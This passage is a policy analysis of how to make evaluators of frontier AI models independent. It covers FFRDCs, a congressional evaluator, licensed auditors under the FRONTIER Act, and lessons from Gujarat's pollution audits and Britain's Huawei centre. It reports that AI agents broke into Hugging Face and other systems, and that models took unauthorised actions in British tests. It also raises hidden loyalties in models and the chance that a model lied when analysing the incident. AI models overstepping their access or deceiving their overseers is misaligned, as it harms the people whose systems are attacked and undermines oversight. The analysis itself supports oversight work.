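The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) to give a second opinion on the NSA's reviews. These non-profit or university-run bodies work mainly for a government sponsor. A centre would do the technical assessment, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product's security and officials decide whether to authorise it.

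The federation names four suitable centres:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers. The federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this would be manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

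Those contracts are also the main objection to using the centres, which are independent of the developers but not of the department that includes the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so the NSA's director would get a second opinion from an organisation that depends on his agency for most of its work. A sponsor must review at least every five years whether it still needs its centre, and a centre that embarrassed its sponsor might worry about the next review.

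A dependent assessor can still catch an honest mistake in the NSA's test design, since sponsors pay these centres for technical advice and usually want it to be right. The arrangement would be much less reliable if the NSA wanted a particular answer, for example because it was keen to use the model.

A different sponsor would reduce the problem. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs, and in 2014 NIST set up one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. A centre like these could employ cleared staff without depending on the NSA for its future. Because agencies would keep the final decision, somebody outside them would also need to know when they had overruled the assessor, in order to tell whether the second opinion had made any difference.

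The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". This would meet one of De Mooy's demands whoever did the evaluating.

### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in the GAO or in a new body with similar protection from the president. The evaluator would test for hidden loyalties in the models that government offices use, including the ordinary commercial versions. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

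The head of the GAO serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him or her early. This is much stronger protection than CAISI's director has, but it limits what the office can do. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The GAO could therefore test a model and report that it was dangerous, but could not order the developer to withdraw it.

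The evaluator would have difficulty getting enough access. Anyone can buy an account and question a commercial model, but finding a secret loyalty would probably require the model's parameters and training data, which the developer controls. FAI wants Congress to give the evaluator legal authority to test models, but that authority would be of little use unless it covered the parameters and training data.

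FAI also suggests that developers might cooperate willingly. If outsiders regularly examined a developer's models, the company could tell an official who wanted a hidden loyalty built into a model that somebody would find it. This might appeal to a company that feared such pressure, but not to one that hoped to gain from pleasing the official. The argument also depends on the auditors finding the loyalty, which even auditors with full access cannot yet guarantee.

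Staffing would be hard too. The GAO has had a science and technology team since 2019, but frontier developers want to hire the same specialists and pay much more. The GAO could hire contractors, but many people with the right skills work for organisations that depend on the developers for access.

An evaluator of this kind would depend on Congress instead of the president, and Congress could cut its funding. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, though Congress did not adopt the cut. In 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by ending its funding. When one party holds both Congress and the White House, the majority might also not want to hear that a model favours the president.

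FAI does not want to wait for Congress to act. It points out that congressional offices mostly use the same products as the public, so independent researchers could start checking those products now.

### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Private auditors could supply expertise that the government finds hard to hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the work as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims. The auditor would also use non-public information to judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper covers misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

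Audits would cover the whole company as well as its models. A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it, and a safe model can become dangerous if the company fails to stop thieves from copying it. The NSA's benchmark, by contrast, measures only how good a model is at hacking.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best that auditors do today. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at the company more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more, and at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody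 can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The levels would be useful whoever did the evaluating. If the NSA or CAISI announced that it had cleared a model, a hospital would want to know whether the reviewers had checked the developer's explanations or simply believed them.

The paper also calls for a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, and the government would approve its standards. Several of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. They do acknowledge that the most demanding audits are not yet possible, which makes their case somewhat more credible.

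### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation by METR, a non-profit evaluator, shows how much outsiders can learn when a company invites them in, and what they may have to accept in return. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

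OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the general terms and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR reported no such removal.

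OpenAI gave METR more access as the investigation went on. It first provided about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR concluded that the full set covered the great majority of the relevant activity. An outsider who can publish the limits of an investigation therefore has some leverage even without legal powers.

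The team still had to rely on OpenAI in ways that would trouble an ordinary auditor. It could not question the main model involved. The team had too much material to read, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out.

METR was also unusually frank about its dependence on good relations with AI companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that voluntary access can affect a report. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that evaluators who work with AI companies "have to stay on their good side". Some testers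 said they now get days with a new model, down from weeks.

Six days was also short for the task. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The FRONTIER Act would make this kind of access a legal duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license private "independent verification organizations".

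The strictest rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to:

- hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems
- accept a report at least every six months, which the verifier sends to the government and the company at the same time
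- publish a redacted version within 30 days and explain what it has removed

These terms are much better for the evaluator than METR's were. The company could not edit the report before the government saw it, and the verifier would have to describe any important limits on its access. Officials could challenge a redaction and order further assessments. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

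The verifier would still depend on the developer, which would choose it, and on the under secretary, who would set most of the rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need a verifier, so losing a single client could seriously hurt a verifier's business. Under the bill, the GAO would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

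Verifiers would also depend on the under secretary, who would be appointed by the Commerce Secretary and could revoke their licences. A hostile secretary could use this power against a verifier that had cleared a company the administration disliked. One ground for revocation is approving a model that turns out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to report every weakness they find, but also to exaggerate minor ones. The bill protects them from most lawsuits, which should slightly reduce the temptation to exaggerate.

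The verifiers would judge a company's safety practices but would not necessarily test each model before release, so they would complement the NSA's reviews more than replace them.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, whereas the export controls on Fable had no set end date. A company whose model was suspended could demand a hearing and go to court. The government could not use any other federal power for this purpose, but officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as Chinese access to the model.

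Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that licensed verifiers would create careers for safety experts outside the developers. They point out that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, and of three break-ins by Anthropic's models, only because companies chose to reveal them. They also note that Boeing does not decide alone whether its aircraft are fit to fly. The 737 MAX shows that an outside check can fail when it relies on what the company chooses to explain, so the verifiers' right to see records and question staff may matter more than their licence. King, a fellow at FAI, supports the bill because it leaves technical standards out of the law, so they can change as models do.

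### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft would have put CAISI into law and had it certify verifiers to audit developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would have moved the centre out of NIST and authorised $100 million for it, five times the ceiling in the bill that the science committee approved. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the centre's director, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

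The draft would also have blocked state AI laws for three years. Transformer reported in the summer that this had nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress, that nobody had formally introduced it, and that its drafters were trying to pass parts of it separately. One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

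None of these bills is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote that month in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections.

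Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. In October she published her own plan for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), so the next Senate bill may not follow the House's approach. President Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

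California has moved faster. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI audits and independent safety assessments. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new auditing duties on frontier developers, which could limit what California can do.

### The five arrangements compared

Of these proposals, the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed legal right of access, and FAI's plan would need a similar one. The other arrangements would leave developers free to refuse access. The last two arrangements need Congress to pass laws, and the table describes them as if it had done so.

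| Arrangement | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can dismiss its head | Classified knowledge | Dependence it removes | Dependence it creates or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies alone | Congress, through defence and intelligence budgets | Developers, voluntarily | The president | Extensive, especially on hacking | Needs no money or free computing from developers | Wants the same models for its own work |
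| Civilian centre with a statute and budget | Congress | Developers, unless the law compels them | Probably the Commerce Secretary | Some, if the security agencies share it | Is harder to abolish and has no spying mission | Relies on security agencies for secrets and on Congress for enough money |
| FFRDCs, with agencies deciding | The sponsor, usually the Defense Department | Developers, through the agencies | The organisation that runs the centre; the sponsor can end its agreement | Extensive | Gives a second opinion without developers' money | Needs its sponsor's continued support |
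| Evaluator answering to Congress | Congress | Developers, under a new law | Congress, if it is part of the GAO | Whatever the agencies hand over | Is largely safe from the president | Needs the support of the majority in Congress |
| Licensed private auditors | The developer | Developers, under the FRONTIER Act | The auditor's own board; the government can revoke its licence | Little, unless the agencies share it | Does not need the developer's goodwill for access | Needs fees from a few large clients and a licence from a political appointee |

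## Rules that protect an evaluator's judgment

In each of the five arrangements, the evaluator depends on a developer, a sponsor, Congress or the president. Certain rules can limit how much that dependence affects a verdict, and most could apply whoever the evaluator is.

### Ten safeguards

| Safeguard | Bias it reduces | Main cost | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning evaluators instead of letting companies choose | Leniency to win repeat business | Skills may fit the model less well | Refuse access, or lobby whoever does the assigning |
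| Paying evaluators from a common fund | Leniency toward the client | A levy or taxes, and somebody to run the fund | Offer free computing or later work |
| Repeat tests by a second team | Hidden or careless results | Computing, staff and time | Collude, or supply a different version of the model |
| Disclosure and recusal | Private stakes in the result | Fewer people for each review | Leave out informal ties, or advise colleagues privately |
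| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Favours to past or future employers | Fewer recruits | Work as a consultant, or join a closely linked firm |
| Separate teams for using and judging models | Reluctance to criticise a useful model | Duplicated expertise | Put both teams under the same boss |
| Written reasons | Decisions on political or personal grounds | Slower decisions | Write the reasons afterwards, in stock phrases |
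| Appeal | Mistakes, and hostility to a company | Delay | Appeal every warning until officials tire |
| Protected dissent | Pressure from managers | A less clear verdict | Punish dissenters through pay or postings |
| Scheduled public summaries | Quiet suppression | Work to remove secrets | Publish on time but reveal nothing |

Appeals can introduce their own bias. A company will appeal against a warning but never against a lenient verdict, so a reviewer who wants to avoid an appeal has a reason to be lenient. Letting a dissenting tester ask for a review as well would partly correct this.

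Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for testers who join developers and for developers' staff who become testers. These would be a particular burden in AI, where few people are qualified and knowledge of frontier models quickly goes out of date. A narrower rule could bar testers only from joining companies whose models they had reviewed. But US patent examiners favoured firms near their future employer as well as the employer itself, so a narrow ban would miss some of the favouritism.

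Separating the people at the NSA who review models from those who use them would help only if the reviewers had their own technical staff and reported to a different superior than the users did. At the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulators reported to the same commissioners as the staff who promoted nuclear power.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such rules can work comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of the plants most likely to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The scheme already barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees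 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They randomly divided a provisional list of 633 plants in two regions, then dropped those that turned out not to need an audit. This left 233 plants under new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

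- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat tests. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

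Under the old rules, auditors routinely reported false readings. They reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but in repeat tests 59% were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

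The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit or cut off their power, but it took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

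The researchers introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part had some effect of its own. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also warn that, over a period longer than two years, the people repeating the tests might start to collude with the auditors.

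### What would carry over to AI testing

Repeat testing would carry over best to AI models, because a developer can give two teams exactly the same model, whereas a factory's emissions can change between two visits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes how outside assessors can rerun a developer's tests, usually concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The forum warns that repeating every test takes a lot of computing power, may expose company secrets, and will not give identical results because models behave partly at random. Its members have an interest in stressing these difficulties, but results do vary between runs.

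In the British tests from August 2026, models took unauthorised actions in about 8.2% of runs. If that were one model's true rate, a second team that ran it 20 times would have an 18% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions (0.918²⁰). With 60 runs, the chance would fall below 1%. A second team that sees none therefore needs enough runs to tell whether that was chance or the first report was false.

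Random checks are also better at catching a habit than a single lie. If the second team repeats a fifth of the results and always recognises a false one, its chance of catching at least one of *k* false results is:

1 − 0.8ᵏ

If a second team repeats a random 20% of an evaluator's results, its chance of catching at least one false result is 20% when there is one, 67% when there are five and 89% when there are ten. A pollution auditor in Gujarat filed dozens of readings a year, so one who habitually lied was likely to be caught. An AI review may depend on a single finding, so the second team should repeat every result near the threshold as well as a random share of the rest.

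A common fund would also be fairly easy to copy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A fund could have paid for the model access that METR received free from OpenAI, but it would not have given METR a right to enter OpenAI's building.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If only three or four teams were qualified, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again and might still want to stay on good terms with it. Still, the developer could no longer choose its evaluator or dismiss it over one report.

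Under the executive order, though, a developer could refuse to submit a model to a team it disliked. Gujarat's plants were legally required to file audits, yet about 30% filed none in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old rules the most polluting plants were especially likely not to file. A voluntary scheme for AI could miss the most dangerous models in the same way.

Of these rules, paying evaluators for accuracy would work least well for AI models. Gujarat's auditors and the colleges that rechecked their work used the same standard methods to measure pollution, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of what an AI model can do. Two teams may agree because both missed the same flaw, so paying testers to match each other would reward conventional tests. A bonus for flaws that a second team confirms would be better.

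More honest reports might also change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants', because the regulator could shut a plant, while the NSA cannot stop a release. An honest warning would have to influence developers mainly through their customers, who would need to hear about it.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has published severe findings about a company's products even though the company employed the evaluators. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, became a major supplier to British networks in the 2000s. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire, where security-cleared British staff looked for flaws in its products. Huawei paid for the centre and its staff's salaries.

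Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to be seen to provide it. The committee wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. Kim Darroch, the UK National Security Adviser, reviewed the question in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) and decided against this. He thought GCHQ employees would find it harder to get full access to Huawei's code and engineers, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. He recommended stronger controls instead, and the government adopted them:

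- GCHQ leads the appointment of the centre's senior staff.
- An oversight board checks the centre's competence and independence. GCHQ chairs it, Huawei provides the deputy chair, and GCHQ decides if members disagree.
- Security-cleared outside auditors, whom the government pays, check every year whether the centre can work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* advised that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the Oversight Board said it could give "only limited assurance" of this. According to the trade site Commsrisk, the 2018 report was the board's first not to give Huawei's technology a clean bill of health.

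The next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and security. The centre had examined 39 products in a year and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. In one product, Huawei's programmers had given unsafe functions the names of safe ones, which could hide bad code from anyone checking it. The centre also could not confirm that the code it had examined was the code running in British networks. Huawei's executives on the board agreed to the report, and Huawei presented the findings in a statement as a sign that the arrangement was working.

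### Did the rules produce the candour?

The rules probably helped protect the judgment of HCSEC's evaluators. Like the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, they worked for the company they were judging, but their director, not Huawei's managers, controlled their pay and promotion. GCHQ also checked the centre's technical work and approved the list of products to test.

The rules cannot fully explain the change, because much the same rules were in force in 2016, when the verdict was favourable. The yearly independence audit does not explain it either, since Ernst & Young, which carried it out, found no serious problem in either period. The audit covered matters such as budgets and hiring, but not the quality of the testing.

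Greater skill may explain part of the change. The centre grew from 30 staff to 38 between the 2016 and 2019 reports, and its techniques improved. But it had already described many of the engineering problems in a 2016 internal report, and Huawei rejected the findings. If Commsrisk is right, the board's 2017 report was still favourable. The rules therefore let evaluators report bad news internally, but the public did not get a severe verdict until 2018. Confirming the findings may have caused some of that delay.

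The rules also did not require the government to publish anything. The board had to report to the National Security Adviser, who could decide who received its reports. Publication therefore depended on the government's willingness, and the government was more willing because of its distance from Huawei. GCHQ had no known need for Huawei's equipment in its own work, and the government was already suspicious of a Chinese supplier, so missing a flaw was likely to embarrass it more than announcing one.

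Britain was not entirely distant from Huawei, however. Officials had known since 2003 that the company wanted a large contract with BT, Britain's main network operator. They did not tell ministers about the security concerns until 2006, having judged that blocking the deal would do too much harm to trade and diplomatic relations. Huawei later promised £1.2 billion of investment. When the 2019 report came out, ministers were still reviewing which suppliers to allow and had not yet settled on excluding Huawei. GCHQ's cyber security centre also said it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, a statement that a reviewer looking only for reasons to exclude Huawei might have left out.

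Distance and rules therefore probably both mattered, but a single case is not enough to separate their effects. The NSA is much closer to American developers than GCHQ was to Huawei, because it uses their models. Copying the British rules would give the NSA better access and more independent testers, but the rules would also have to require it to publish, which Britain was already willing to do.

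Such rules also have to be maintained. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* disclosed that Huawei's letter confirming the centre's authority had arrived late, and that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's choice of products to test.

### One review from start to finish

A review of an AI model could combine several of these safeguards. The following timetable is only an illustration, and fits the testing into the order's 30 days:

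1. On day 1, an office outside the NSA picks a test team by lot from those with the right skills and no recent ties to the developer. It records a digital fingerprint of the model, so that anyone can later check whether the developer released the same version.
2. By day 15, the team sends its findings, including any dissent, to the NSA, the developer and the Commerce Department's inspector general at the same time.
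3. By day 22, a second body repeats a random fifth of the tests and every result near the threshold.
4. By day 30, the developer has had a chance to correct factual errors. If the two bodies disagree by more than a margin set in advance, the inspector general checks whether anyone hid or altered a result and can order a third test.
5. On day 45, the office publishes an unclassified summary. It gives the version tested, the kinds of danger covered, the verdict, how often the repeat tests agreed, and whether anyone dissented or withheld anything. If the developer has not announced the model, the summary uses a code name.

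The inspector general would not need to decide which team was right about the science. If the disagreement remained on day 45, the summary would include it. The Commerce Department's inspector general is a better choice than the NSA's, whose investigations the defence secretary can stop.

The published agreement rate would give outsiders evidence about the evaluator's honesty. In the earlier invented example, outsiders thought there was a 50% chance that the evaluator suppressed half its adverse findings, so they put the risk after a "clear" verdict at 10%. Suppose that such an evaluator would hide five findings a year and that the second body repeats a fifth of the reviews. A dishonest evaluator would escape detection for a year with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. If an honest one always passes, a year without a serious disagreement lowers the chance of dishonesty to:

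0.33 / (1 + 0.33) ≈ 25%

The estimated risk after a "clear" verdict then falls to about 7.6%, and after a second clean year to about 6.2%. At that point, the hospital that accepts a risk below 7% could use the model. Trust would take longer to build with fewer reviews, or if the second team shared the first one's blind spots.

### If somebody objects

Suppose the team finds a serious weakness and the developer says the test was unrealistic. The developer can submit evidence, and the team can change its finding, but the original stays on file with an explanation. The developer can ask the office to remove trade secrets from the summary, but not to remove the verdict. It might threaten to withhold its next model. Because the publication date is fixed, the NSA could not offer to keep the findings secret in return for access. But a developer that disliked the rule could still stay out of a voluntary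 scheme, and only a law could prevent that.

The NSA might object to publication because it uses the model or wants to exploit a flaw that the finding would expose. It could classify the details, and the public summary would then include the verdict and a notice that the NSA had withheld the rest. If it classified the verdict too, the public would learn only that a review had taken place and that the NSA was keeping the result secret. A cautious hospital would then have to treat the model as unreviewed. The inspector general could still read the full findings and tell Congress if the NSA seemed to be hiding a mistake.

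The White House could ask for a softer verdict, but the developer and the inspector general would already have the original. If the White House acted against a company whose model the testers had cleared, as may have happened with Fable, the summary would show that the decision was not based on their findings. Officials could still rely on other intelligence, but they would have to say so.

The president could also cancel the summaries, dismiss the inspector general or revoke the whole scheme if it rested on an executive order. A missed deadline would at least be obvious, whereas CAISI had no publication deadline when it stopped releasing reports. Congress could write the deadline into law and require the team to send its findings to the GAO as well. The president could not dismiss the head of the GAO for reporting those findings, though he might still try to classify them.
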